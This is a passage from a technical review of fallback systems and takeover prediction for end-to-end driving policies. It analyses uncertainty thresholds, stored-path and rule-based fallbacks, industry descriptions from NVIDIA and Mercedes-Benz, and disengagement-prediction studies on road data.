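An automatic fallback avoids the delay of a human driver looking up from a phone or finding the steering wheel. Its response time is roughly the time the computer takes to measure the uncertainty, compare it with the threshold and send a command to the brakes. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) timed a large end-to-end planner on a data-centre graphics processor. The planner alone took 244 milliseconds per frame, and adding an uncertainty check with a stored fallback path raised this to 256 milliseconds.

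That is close to the 0.35 seconds in UN Regulation 157's formula for avoiding a collision. The table shows the shortest useful warning before a stationary obstacle, calculated with this formula using 0.35 seconds for the fallback and average takeover times of 1.5 seconds for attentive drivers and 2.7 seconds for distracted drivers.

| Who brakes, and how hard | Warning needed at 30 mph | Warning needed at 70 mph |
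|---|---|---|
| Fallback, 6 m/s² | 1.5 s | 3.0 s |
| Attentive driver, 6 m/s² | 2.6 s | 4.1 s |
| Distracted driver, 6 m/s² | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Fallback, 3 m/s² | 2.6 s | 5.6 s |

A fallback that brakes gently loses much of this advantage. At 70 mph it needs more warning than a distracted driver who brakes hard. Gentle braking is tempting because most alarms are false, and a needless hard stop on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision.

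### What a fallback must do without the policy

According to NVIDIA's safety report on automated vehicles, a Level 3 or Level 4 system must keep operating safely after a failure until it reaches a minimal risk condition. The car therefore needs backup brakes, steering and power. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, has backups for all three and for some of its sensors, according to Automotive Industries' *Mercedes-Benz backs redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022). A Motor Authority test-drive report adds that the steering has a complete second set of wiring, and that the backups let the car keep driving for a ten-second handover after a fault.

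Duplicate hardware protects against broken parts, but it does not help when every part works and the policy encounters a scene it has not learned to handle. An uncertainty alarm is meant for this situation, in which the car needs a different way of deciding what to do.

Braking in the lane requires the least information, but it leaves the car standing in traffic. Following a stored path works only if the path fits the road ahead. A rule-based planner can drive to the hard shoulder, but it must know where the lanes and the other vehicles are. If it gets that information from the policy's image layers, the planner will miss whatever they miss, as RiskMonitor does.

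### Braking when sampled networks disagree

Michelmore and colleagues tested a braking fallback in CARLA in 2019, in the same study as the roundabout comparison. The car, driven by a controller trained on safe human driving, started 40 metres from an obstacle on a single road. The main trigger was decision confidence, the share of sampled networks whose command is close to the one the car is about to follow. Mutual information was a second trigger.

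| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 0.45 or less | Drive on |
| 0.7 or more | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take control |

Suppose 100 sampled networks are each certain of their choice, but some would steer left and the others right. If they split 85 to 15, decision confidence is 0.85 and mutual information is 0.42, so the car drives on. At 75 to 25, mutual information rises to 0.56 and the car slows down. The car alerts the operator at 65 to 35 and brakes at 55 to 45.

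Slowing down first is a sensible use of a weak signal. A false alarm then delays the car by a few seconds, and a correct alarm makes the later stop much easier, because a car at 20 mph needs less than half the braking distance of a car at 30 mph.

To choose the thresholds, the team first let the car drive toward the obstacle without a fallback and tracked its uncertainty. Mutual information rose sharply as the car got close, so they set thresholds that would stop the car at a similar rise in later runs.

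The reported results are for the controller trained by variational inference. Without the fallback, it never got through the unfamiliar setting safely, so its estimated probability of safety was 0.00. With the fallback, the estimate rose to 0.90 ± 0.05. In the setting it had trained in, the estimate was 1.00 and the car never stopped to request a takeover.

This is one of the few experiments in which a car avoided crashes by acting on its policy's uncertainty. However, the team set the thresholds after watching the car approach the obstacle, so the 0.90 does not measure how well they would work with a different obstacle. The paper also omits the car's speed and the time between the alarm and the would-be crash.

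The test for needless stops has a larger gap because it didn't include an unfamiliar setting that was harmless. The car faced an unfamiliar setting with an obstacle and a familiar setting it could handle, so a controller that braked whenever anything looked new would have done well in both tests. That controller would also have stopped on the first snowy road, even if the policy could drive there.

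### How many networks to sample

Decision confidence is estimated from a limited number of sampled networks, and the thresholds for alerting and braking are only 0.1 apart. If the true value is 0.65, midway between the thresholds, the error must stay below 0.05 for the measured value to fall between them too. By the sampling bound from the 2019 study, this takes 738 samples at 95% confidence. With 128 samples, the margin of error is about 0.12, which is larger than the gap between the thresholds. A measured value of 0.65 could then come from a true value anywhere between 0.53 and 0.77, so the right response could be to brake, alert the operator or drive on.

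The bound is cautious because it holds for any true share. For shares near 0.65, the usual formula for a proportion's margin of error gives about 0.08 with 128 samples, which is still most of the gap between the thresholds.

At ten frames a second, a confidence of 95% per frame also permits an error larger than the margin about once every two seconds. Reducing the chance of such an error to one in a million per frame, with the same margin of 0.05, takes 2,902 samples. This is only about four times as many, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. The 2019 controllers might manage that many samples, because only their last few layers varied and the computer could run the earlier layers once per image. A policy with dropout throughout would need thousands of nearly complete passes for each image.

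### Flagging failures among real recordings

One obstacle on one road gives little idea of how often a fallback would interrupt ordinary driving. Sima and colleagues tested a fallback on 12,146 frames of recorded real driving from NAVSIM, a benchmark for planners. For each frame, the planner received camera images and laser measurements from the last 1.5 seconds and planned the next four. A program then scored the plan:

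score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The planner was Hydra-MDP, which won the benchmark's 2024 competition. It gives a score to each of 8,192 ready-made paths and picks the best. Ordinary entropy has the same trouble with near-identical paths here as in VADv2, so Sima and colleagues measured entropy over directions:

1. Choose 100 candidate paths, favouring those that score well on average.
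2. Pick five of them to represent sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. Assign every candidate to the nearest of the five.
4. Add up the planner's scores in each group and divide by the total, which gives five shares.
5. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

The result, called cluster entropy, is zero when one direction has all the score and reaches its maximum of log 5, or 1.61, when all five have equal shares. The alarm threshold was 0.8, half the maximum. Shares of 90% forward and 5% on each side give 0.39, well below the threshold. Shares of 50% forward, 45% slight left and 5% slight right give 0.86, which triggers the alarm.

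An even split between just two of the five directions gives an entropy of only 0.69. A planner split evenly between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right would therefore not trigger the alarm. The groups also depend on direction, so uncertainty between braking and continuing in the same lane may not raise the entropy at all.

Sima and colleagues counted a plan as a failure if its score was zero, which was the case for 15.6% of frames. Cluster entropy flagged 62.8% of the failures, and its verdict was correct for 73.6% of all frames. These figures determine the rest of the table, given here per 1,000 frames:

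| | Plan failed | Plan did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98 | 206 | 304 |
| Not flagged | 58 | 638 | 696 |

The cluster-entropy alarm flagged about 30% of frames. About 32% of the flagged plans were failures, roughly twice the 15.6% expected from flagging frames at random. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 84.4% of frames.

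Most of that gain came without the clustering. Entropy over the 100 ungrouped candidates caught 61.7% of failures with about 29% precision. Semantic entropy, a version that grouped paths by their predicted scores instead of their direction, caught 62.5% with about 31% precision.

Raising the threshold did not make the alarm much more reliable. The supplement gives results for semantic entropy at five thresholds. From the lowest to the highest, the share of failures caught fell from 75% to 11%, while precision rose only from about 26% to 32%. Even at the highest threshold, the planner could handle most of the flagged frames.

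The failure count is inconsistent with Hydra-MDP's average score of 90.3 on these frames. If 15.6% of plans had scored zero, the average could not have exceeded 84.4. An average of 90.3 means that at most 9.7% scored zero. The test of failure detection may have used a different definition of failure or different frames, so the precision figures are less certain than they look.

### Replacing flagged plans with stored paths

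For the fallback, Sima and colleagues picked the 20 paths from the planner's vocabulary that had the highest average scores. When the uncertainty was above the threshold, the planner switched from its planned path to the closest of these 20.

| How the planner was used | Score | Progress | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 90.3 | 86.5 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| With stored fallback paths | 64.2 | 8.2 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
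| With network updates (Centaur) | 92.6 | 85.9 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 94.8 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |

The fallback prevented most of the collisions, but the car hardly moved. A stationary plan that harms nobody gets full marks for everything except progress and scores 7/12, or 58. The fallback scored only slightly higher, at 64.2. Stored paths probably tend to be short because of how the team chose them. A path that goes far along a straight road would leave the road on a bend and score zero there, so a very short path can have a better average.

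Replacing the plans in 30.4% of frames cannot account for the fall in average progress from 86.5 to 8.2. Even if every replaced plan went from full progress to none, the average would drop by only 30.4 points, to 56.1. For the average to fall to 8.2, at least 78% of the plans had to change.

The supplement doesn't resolve this. It describes running the planner on every frame, selecting the likely failures by their uncertainty, and applying the fallback only to those. It also reports a similarly large drop for another planner, TransFuser, whose progress fell from 79.3 to between 13 and 15.

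Sima and colleagues' explanation of the scores also conflicts with their detection results. They write that cluster entropy scored lower than semantic entropy because it triggered the fallback most often, but the results imply that cluster entropy flagged about 30% of frames and semantic entropy 32%. The fallback may have run on far more frames than the detector flagged, perhaps nearly all of them, which would also explain why progress collapsed with every uncertainty measure they tried.

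If the fallback were limited to 30% of frames, every stored path scored 58, and all other plans kept the average of 90.3, a rough calculation gives a total of about 81. The fallback would probably still lower the score, by about ten points instead of 26, because two thirds of the plans it replaced were not failures.

NAVSIM also makes a fallback look worse than it might be in a moving car. It scores each four-second plan separately, and the plan never changes what the planner sees next. On a road, a car that slowed for one uncertain frame could get a clearer view and drive on a second later. But a car that stopped for a third of its camera frames would be useless, and Sima and colleagues expect that such a system would depend too heavily on human intervention.

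### Making the network less uncertain

Their alternative, Centaur, changes the network while it drives. After each frame, the computer calculates how a small change in each weight would change the cluster entropy. It averages these gradients over the last four frames and moves the weights one small step in the direction that lowers the entropy:

new weights = old weights − 0.0001 × average gradient

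The update changes only the part of the network that scores paths, not the image layers, and it works without being given the correct path. It assumes that a high-scoring path is suspect if similar paths score badly. At one roundabout, Hydra-MDP chose a path to the slight left that scored far above similar paths and would have led into oncoming traffic. After the update, it chose a path to the slight right, where scores were more consistent.

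The updates raised the average score by 2.3 points with almost no loss of progress. The largest gain was in time to collision, from 93.9 to 98.0. On the benchmark's official leaderboard, which averages three training runs, Centaur scored 92.1 and the version with semantic entropy scored 91.9. The standard deviations were 0.3 and 0.2, so the choice of entropy measure may not matter.

Sima and colleagues also collected 229 difficult frames, such as roundabouts, bad weather and unprotected left turns. Centaur scored 74.1 on them, compared with 56.5 for Hydra-MDP and 94.7 for the human drivers. This comparison favours Centaur because the team chose frames on which Hydra-MDP had done badly, and almost any change to Hydra-MDP is likely to improve its results on those frames. Centaur scored lower than Hydra-MDP in scenes where the car had to give way (59.3 compared with 71.6), although there were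 only 11 of those.

The update lowers uncertainty without adding information about the scene, so it can make a network more certain of a wrong plan. It also does little when the network is already certain. In one example from the paper, Hydra-MDP had given a bad path a high score, and the update could not correct this.

The method could also interfere with a takeover alarm. If the car measured uncertainty only after the update had reduced it, the driver might not hear an alarm. The alarm would have to use the uncertainty from before the update. One variant in the supplement comes close to this, as it updates the network only when semantic entropy is above a threshold. It scored 91.3 and took 280 milliseconds per frame, compared with 91.8 and 313 milliseconds for updates at every frame.

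### Switching to another controller

A fallback can also be a second driving program, such as another learned policy, that takes over the whole task. Michelmore and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which an ensemble of Bayesian networks drove a one-fifth-scale car around an oval track. The networks used different inputs, stereo images and GPS.

Giving policies different inputs addresses a weakness of ordinary ensembles, whose members share the same camera and recordings. Glare that blinds the camera does not affect a GPS receiver. But a system that hands control to the policy with the lower uncertainty score needs both scores on a common scale. A GPS policy whose outputs vary little between samples would always score as more certain than a camera policy, even with a parked car ahead. An oval track is also an easy test for a GPS policy, which cannot detect obstacles.

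The other common choice is a rule-based controller. In a Simplex architecture, a decision program switches between a more capable but less predictable controller and a simple, well-tested backup. In *Causal Scene Narration*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one in the CARLA simulator around LMDrive, a driving model based on a language model. The backup was CARLA's own traffic program, which has access to the map and the true position of every road user.

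Their decision program used rules instead of uncertainty. It would switch to the backup if the route required a turn but the planned path did not bend at least 20 degrees in that direction, or if the car applied the throttle for about 1.5 seconds without moving. The backup would then drive at reduced speed for at least a second before LMDrive could regain control.

Neither rule triggered on the 16 test routes, which the cars drove five times in each configuration. The monitor still affected the driving, because it also limited steering and throttle while LMDrive was in control. The table shows the results for a version of LMDrive with extra training on ranked actions. "Better text" means the model also received a written description linking hazards to the planned manoeuvre.

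| Version | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|
| LMDrive | 32.5 | 44.9% |
| With the direction monitor | 33.2 | 44.5% |
| With a time-to-collision monitor | 22.0 | 33.7% |
| With better text | 40.5 | 51.9% |
| With better text and the direction monitor | 35.7 | 48.6% |

With better text, LMDrive made sharper evasive manoeuvres, which the monitor's limits cut short, according to Li and colleagues. The loss of almost five points is not conclusive, since the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. The time-to-collision monitor more clearly worsened performance. The car completed less of its route and committed more infractions, so caution alone does not explain the lower score.

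The direction monitor never triggered the backup, so these results don't measure how well the backup would have driven. They do show that a safety program can make a policy worse without ever taking over. A rule aimed at one known kind of error can also miss the failures that actually happen. LMDrive broke neither rule but completed less than half of its routes. An uncertainty trigger is less specific and might have caught more of these failures, but Li and colleagues did not try one.

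### Calling on slower reasoning

A car can also respond to uncertainty by querying a more capable model. Large vision-language models can identify strange objects better than the small programs in a car, but they are slow and may run in a distant data centre. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to query one.

Chen and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the car's surroundings is the wrong trigger, because much of it has no effect on the car's path. Their system, SIGMA, generates several versions of the scene that fit the sensor data and plans a path for each. It then estimates the "expected planning gain", which is how much better the plan would be, on average, if the true version were known.

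In an invented example, an object in the lane is equally likely to be a plastic bag or a rock. Steering around it carries a penalty of 10 points for delay and risk. Driving straight on carries a penalty of 6 if it is a bag and 100 if it is a rock. Without further information, the best choice is to steer around it. If the object were identified, the car would drive over a bag and steer around a rock, for an average penalty of 8. The expected gain is 2 points, so the car should request an identification if doing so adds a penalty of less than 2. If the same object lay on the pavement, the car would drive straight on in either case, and identifying it would gain nothing, although the uncertainty about the object would be just as high.

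In CARLA, SIGMA made half as many unnecessary requests as a system that sent requests at fixed intervals. It also reached its destination more than 6% more often and finished up to 26.2% sooner among moving obstacles. The car had separate programs for perception and planning, so it was not fully end-to-end. An end-to-end policy has no list of objects to vary, so the method would need some other way to produce alternative scenes.

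The same test would improve a takeover alarm, because there is little reason to interrupt the driver if every version of a scene leads to the same plan. The test cannot help when the system's versions do not include the true one, which is likely in the least familiar scenes.

A driving system that consults a slower model still needs a fallback that can brake. In SIGMA, the onboard planner keeps control, and a remote model only suggests a route or corrects the description of the scene. If the remote model's answer arrives after the car has reached an object, the onboard planner has already had to handle that object alone.

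### What NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have published

Cars with two driving systems are already on sale, including the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA describes the car's DRIVE AV software as an end-to-end system that does the main driving, with a classical safety system running in parallel to add "redundancy and safety guardrails". NVIDIA does not explain in its announcement what determines which system controls the car.

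Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the clearest statement that a system's confidence determines when the fallback takes over, in a speech quoted in TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026). When the system is "not very confident", he said, a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to "a simpler, safer guardrail system". This closely resembles the proposal for human takeover, with a classical system in place of the driver.

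NVIDIA's (2025) product brief on Halos, its safety system for automated vehicles, includes a diagram with boxes for "Anomalies and Uncertainty" and "Safety Guardrails", and a choice between a validated end-to-end plan and a fallback plan. The company's safety report recommends combining AI models with high-quality uncertainty measurement and guardrails. Neither document gives a measure of uncertainty or a threshold.

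Other accounts describe rule-based safeguards. Ksenia Se, a technology writer, interviewed Ali Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, during a ride in a CLA. In an example from the interview, the end-to-end model detects a gap and plans to turn right at a red light where this is forbidden, and the classical system blocks the turn regardless of the model's confidence. A 2026 NVIDIA article about its robotaxi software also describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

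The two descriptions are compatible. A rule can block a forbidden turn however certain the policy is, which covers some of the silent failures that an uncertainty alarm misses. Low confidence can trigger a switch in an unusual scene that no rule covers. Both depend on the classical system's perception, because that system cannot stop for a red light it has not detected.

Mercedes-Benz has said less about the choice. George reports in *I Tried Mercedes' Answer To Tesla Full Self-Driving. It Handles City Streets* that Lucas Bolster, the company's manager of automated and assisted driving, said that two AI models run in parallel and that this helps with validation and safety goals. That differs from NVIDIA's description of one end-to-end and one classical system, unless Bolster was counting the classical system's neural networks as a second model.

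None of these accounts explains how the software measures confidence, how often control switches, or how often the switch was necessary. In the CLA, a Level 2 car, the driver supervises both systems and can correct a bad switch. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes plans for a Level 4 version that also combines end-to-end and classical driving systems. In such a robotaxi, the classical system would have to bring the car to a safe stop without a driver's help.

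## What road data show about predicting takeovers

In a simulator, researchers predict crashes or departures from the track, and the program records exactly when these happen. Road recordings contain very few crashes because a driver usually takes over first. Researchers therefore try to predict disengagements, the moments when the automated system switches off. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) distinguishes automatic disengagements, triggered by the car's own safety checks, from manual ones, triggered by the driver.

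A manual disengagement records a driver's decision, which may have little to do with the policy. Drivers take over to leave at an exit, to pass a slow lorry or because they feel like driving. They also sometimes leave a failing system on. In the simulator study of silent failures, drivers did not respond to about 15% of the failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that imperfect human supervision produces both false positives and false negatives in disengagement data.

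This affects the score of any alarm that researchers test against takeovers. The table shows how such a test would count an alarm that sounds only when the policy is failing.

| | Driver takes over | Driver does not take over |
|---|---|---|
| Policy is failing | Alarm sounds and counts as correct | Alarm sounds and counts as false |
| Policy is driving well | No alarm, which counts as a miss | No alarm, which counts as correct |

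Lead time was also measured from the warning to the crash in the simulator tests, but on the road it is measured from the warning to the takeover. If a warning comes five seconds before the takeover, and the driver takes over two seconds before a crash would have happened, the lead time is five seconds by the road definition and seven by the simulator definition. Nobody can measure the extra two seconds on the road, because the crash never happens.

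### Errors compared with a human driver

One early predictor used no takeovers at all. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, worked with about 150,000 short recordings of people driving in Switzerland, which they divided into three equal parts:

1. They trained an end-to-end policy on the first part. It predicted the steering-wheel angle and speed from four video frames and the car's recent movements.
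2. They ran this policy on the second part and trained another network to recognise the scenes that came before its large errors.
3. They tested both networks on the third part.

The second part had to be data the policy had not been trained on. A policy makes unusually few errors on its own training data, so the failure predictor would have learned from an unrealistically low error rate.

A scene counted as a failure if the policy's angle or speed differed from the driver's by more than a set limit at any time in the next two seconds. The strictest limits were 5 degrees and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10 degrees and 5 km/h.

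Hecker and colleagues then calculated how many failures would remain if a person drove through the scenes with the highest predicted risk, and compared this with handing over the same share of the driving at regular intervals. When a person drives a quarter of the time, they report a "safety gain" of 19% under the strictest limits and 154% under the loosest. The gain appears to compare the failures left by the two methods. If so, handing over at regular intervals leaves 75% of failures, while handing over by predicted risk leaves 63% under the strictest limits and 30% under the loosest.

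The predictor also did better than Monte Carlo dropout on the same recordings. Such direct comparisons on road data are rare, but this one gave the predictor an advantage because, unlike dropout, it had been trained on the kind of error the test counted.

Many of these failures were harmless. They were most common at junctions, partly because the policy had no information about the driver's route. If the policy planned to go straight and the driver turned right, the test recorded a failure even if both choices were safe. The policy could not have learned where the driver wanted to go from more training data, so this part of its uncertainty was aleatoric.

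### Disengagements of test cars

*Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a Tesla Model S that carried a second steering network on a separate small computer. As the car drove, the computer compared this network's steering angle with that of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot, and a large display notified the driver when the two disagreed. The two systems resemble an ensemble, but different developers built them, so they were less likely to share a fault than five copies of one network would be. According to Kuhn, a threshold on this disagreement predicted Autopilot's disengagements five seconds ahead with 90% accuracy.

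Kuhn used recordings from BMW's prototype automated cars, which drove around Munich for six months with a safety driver at the wheel. The recordings contained 2,549 disengagements, both automatic and manual. Kuhn took the ten seconds before each one and added an equal number of ten-second stretches in which nothing went wrong, for a total of about 14 hours of data. Kuhn then trained several networks on different inputs to distinguish the two groups.

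| Input | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Speed, steering angle, acceleration and turning rate | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Seven seconds before the disengagement, the combined version caught over 86% of failures with a false positive rate below 15%. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) reports that an earlier version, which used only the car's motion and camera images, had an accuracy of more than 85% and a false positive rate of 20% at the same lead time.

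These networks do not measure the policy's uncertainty. Eckehard Steinbach, who led the group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), said in TUM's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* that "we completely ignore what the car thinks". Their advantage over an uncertainty alarm is that they can learn from failures in which the policy's uncertainty was low. When the safety driver intervenes, the failure becomes a training example that can help the networks recognise similar scenes. But they need thousands of recorded failures, and a software update may change which scenes cause them.

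Seven seconds of warning would be enough for many distracted drivers to take over, but the false positive rate is far too high for a car on sale. If the alarm made one decision every ten seconds, a 15% false positive rate would mean 54 false alarms an hour. If the car actually disengaged once an hour, about one alarm in 64 would be correct. The accuracy figures don't reflect this because half of the test sequences ended in a disengagement.

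The networks may also have learned to recognise difficult places rather than approaching failures. The cars drove more slowly before disengagements than in uneventful stretches, and the network that used only the car's motion made most of its mistakes when this pattern did not hold. It tended to miss failures at high speed and raise false alarms at low speed. A network that raised an alarm at every slow, crowded junction would seem to predict failures seven seconds ahead without detecting the failures themselves.

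Its accuracy rose in the last three seconds, so it also responded to something closer to the event. The cars braked harder in those seconds, and some of that braking may have come from the safety driver, who can press the brake before the system records a disengagement.

### Takeovers in everyday driving

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined how much takeover prediction depends on the driver's own movements. Drivers used devices made by comma.ai, which sit behind the windscreen and run openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The devices filmed the road and the driver and recorded signals from the car. The benchmark contains 162 hours of driving by 150 people in 99 car models, with 1,793 takeovers.

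Some form of assistance was active for about 89 of those hours, so a takeover occurred about every three minutes. The best version of PilotNet needed one about every five hours on motorways. The roads and systems differ, but a gap this large suggests that most takeovers in BATON were ordinary choices by the driver.

Many takeovers may not have concerned an end-to-end policy. In 96% of the recorded changes of control, openpilot steered while the car's own adaptive cruise control set the speed. A driver who brakes to end the cruise control may have no complaint about the steering.

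In 92.5% of the takeovers, the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel in the three seconds before the assistance switched off. Wang and colleagues attribute the rest to the system. The six signals they checked do not include the cancel button, so this group could also include drivers who pressed it without touching the pedals or the wheel.

### Before the driver moves

The main test in BATON works in steps of half a second. At each step, a model receives the last five seconds of data and estimates whether a takeover will happen in the next three. Wang and colleagues ran two versions:

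- In the detection test, the model could see the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel.
- In the anticipation test, it could not, and the data before each takeover ended at least one second before the driver's first input.

The score is average precision, which averages the precision of the alarms over all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the base rate, the share of examples in which a takeover follows. The average precision in the table comes from one model, a large set of decision trees that used statistics of the car's signals. The last column gives the best result from any model.

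| Test | Base rate | Average precision | Takeovers caught at one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, driver's inputs visible | 0.120 | 0.478 | 28% |
| Anticipation, driver's inputs hidden | 0.035 | 0.056 | 2% |

In the detection test, alarms detected about 61 of 217 takeovers (28%). Those alarms would not help the driver, who was often already braking or steering, but they could help the car hand over control more smoothly. In the anticipation test, alarms anticipated two of 92 takeovers (2%), and allowing two false alarms an hour did not increase that number.

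Even detection worked well for only some takeovers. Average precision, counted per takeover, was 0.72 when only openpilot's steering switched off, but 0.05 when steering and cruise control switched off together. Wang and colleagues consider the latter case the most relevant to safety.

Wang and colleagues tried to improve anticipation by giving models up to 60 seconds of data, video of the road and the driver, and the driver's posture. They also trained one model to copy the predictions of another that had seen the driver's inputs. These attempts scored between 0.033 and 0.070. Some of the same video features raised the score for predicting when drivers would switch the assistance on from 0.236 to 0.335, so the features did contain useful information. The team concludes that the recordings probably lack the information needed to anticipate takeovers, and suggests measuring drivers' gaze or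 physical state. A driver's plan to stop for petrol may not show in any of these signals until the driver acts on it.

One attempt included uncertainty from a separate network, which predicted a compressed version of the coming video and gave a variance for each prediction. The decision trees received that variance, along with the size of the network's past errors, which the paper calls "surprise". Average precision was 0.043 to 0.049, slightly lower than without these features. This uncertainty was about the coming video and came from a single network, so the result does not show how well disagreement among several steering networks would have predicted takeovers.

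The 2% is far below the 86% from the BMW cars, but the two tests allowed very different numbers of false alarms. An hour contains 1,200 three-second stretches, so one false alarm an hour is a false positive rate of less than 0.1%. The BMW predictor's limit of 15% is about 180 times as high. The BMW takeovers also probably included a larger share of real failures, because the safety drivers were supposed to step in when the system seemed unsafe.

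BATON therefore provides little evidence on whether an uncertainty alarm can predict a policy's failures. If one takeover in 20 followed a failure, an alarm that sounded before every failure and at no other time would still predict only 5% of the takeovers.

### openpilot's forecast of its own disengagement

openpilot's driving network also outputs the probability that the system will disengage, for five periods of different lengths. Wang and colleagues recovered these forecasts from the logs of 26 routes and compared them with the takeovers that followed. Only five of the routes belonged to the test set, with 30 takeovers between them.

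In the detection test, openpilot's forecast had an average precision of 0.293, compared with a base rate of 0.122, so it contained some information about coming takeovers. The decision trees scored 0.771 on the same five routes, but their inputs included the driver's pedals and steering, while openpilot's network works mainly from images of the road. The trees scored only 0.478 on the whole test set, which shows how much results from five routes can vary. Only three takeovers were left for the anticipation test, too few for any conclusion.

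A disengagement forecast estimates how likely a disengagement is, which is different from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose engineers train three networks to make this forecast. At a familiar motorway exit, where most drivers take over, all three give a probability of 0.9. Their mutual information is zero because they agree, even though a takeover is likely. On an unfamiliar road, they give 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. The average is only 0.33, but the mutual information is 0.40 because the networks disagree.

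An alarm based on the forecast would sound at the exit, where the driver already intends to take over, while one based on disagreement would sound on the unfamiliar road. openpilot's single forecast cannot distinguish the two cases, since 0.33 could mean that a third of drivers take over in such places or that the network's training data included no such places.

Engineers can train such a forecast on logged drives by labelling each moment according to whether a disengagement soon followed. Wang and colleagues do not describe how comma.ai trained its version or what openpilot does with the result. If the labels include every takeover, the network will learn drivers' habits as well as the policy's weaknesses. It could then give a high probability of disengagement on a road where the policy drives well but people like to steer for themselves.

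### What prompts drivers to take over

BATON does not record why drivers took over. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the causes of takeovers from an end-to-end policy in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers or safety testers supervised the cars, and each takeover triggered a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. Removing faulty recordings left 11,162 takeovers, but the shares below describe the raw logs, which include the faulty recordings. The two right-hand columns are inferences about how an uncertainty measure might behave, which the study did not test.

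| Cause | Share | Uncertainty might rise if | Uncertainty might stay low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 35.8% | Sampled paths split between turning and going straight on | Every path misses the turn |
| Lane changes | 33.5% | Sampled paths split between two lanes | The driver prefers a different lane |
| Avoiding obstacles | 22.3% | Networks disagree about an unfamiliar object | Every network misses the object |
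| Braking, traffic signals and other | 8.4% | Networks disagree about whether to stop | Every network plans to run the red light |

**Navigation** takeovers include failures to follow the route, such as missing a right turn. The policy may have been driving safely along a familiar road. A program could catch such an error by comparing the planned path with the route, without measuring uncertainty. A rule of this kind never triggered in Li and colleagues' simulator tests, but it would trigger more often with a policy that often misses turns.

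**Lane changes** are harder to interpret because the category does not show whether the driver stopped a dangerous lane change or made one that the policy had not planned. Uncertainty might reveal that the policy's predictions were split between lanes, but much of it could be aleatoric, because experienced drivers also differ about when to change lane. If the policy has misjudged the speed of a car approaching from behind, a forecast of the two cars' paths would give a more direct warning.

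**Avoiding obstacles** is the category closest to the original proposal. In one recorded example, a sanitation worker entered the car's path and the policy did not leave enough room. If such workers were rare in the training data, separately trained networks might plan different paths around this worker, and their disagreement could trigger an alarm. But the policy may have detected the worker and still planned to pass too close, as it had in similar scenes. All the networks might then plan the same bad path.

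An alarm that caught every takeover in this category and none in the others would have a recall of 22%. It could still be very useful, because recall counts all takeovers equally regardless of severity. A missed turn usually delays the trip by a few minutes, while failing to respond to a pedestrian can be fatal.

The mix of causes would differ for other systems. In BATON, openpilot's drivers used a separate cruise control. A policy without route information would produce more takeovers at junctions. Safety testers may also intervene for different reasons than owners do.

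### Late and unnecessary interventions

Ren and colleagues point out that drivers often take over too late or unnecessarily, so a policy that imitates them can learn to react late. To correct for this, they generated versions of each recorded correction that began 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. They also added variations of the policy's own plans, for cases where the driver didn't need to intervene. A second network scored all these paths, and the policy trained on one of them instead of the recording when it scored clearly higher.

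In a simulator, the original policy passed 70.9% of 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from real takeovers. Training on the drivers' corrections as recorded raised this to 75.3%, and the full method raised it to 81.6%. In a similar comparison, the method passed 75.3% of scenes when the corrections could start up to half a second earlier, and 81.5% when they could start up to two and a half seconds earlier. Many corrections therefore probably came at least a second too late.

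When researchers score an alarm against takeovers, a late alarm can count as early if the driver also reacted late. For example, if a driver steered away from a cyclist two seconds later than ideal, an alarm one second before the takeover would count as an early warning, even though the car should have started turning a second before the alarm.

The same recordings could support a better test. The policy in these cars plans 32 paths ten times a second, with a confidence score for each path and a variance for every position along it, and the logs include the model's outputs before each takeover. Ren and colleagues used the logs for training, but researchers could check whether the variance rises more before takeovers to avoid obstacles than before takeovers for navigation. They would need recordings of ordinary driving from the same cars to measure false alarms, and people to judge which interventions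 were necessary. Because all 32 paths come from one network, testing epistemic uncertainty would also require running several separately trained planners on the recorded sensor data.
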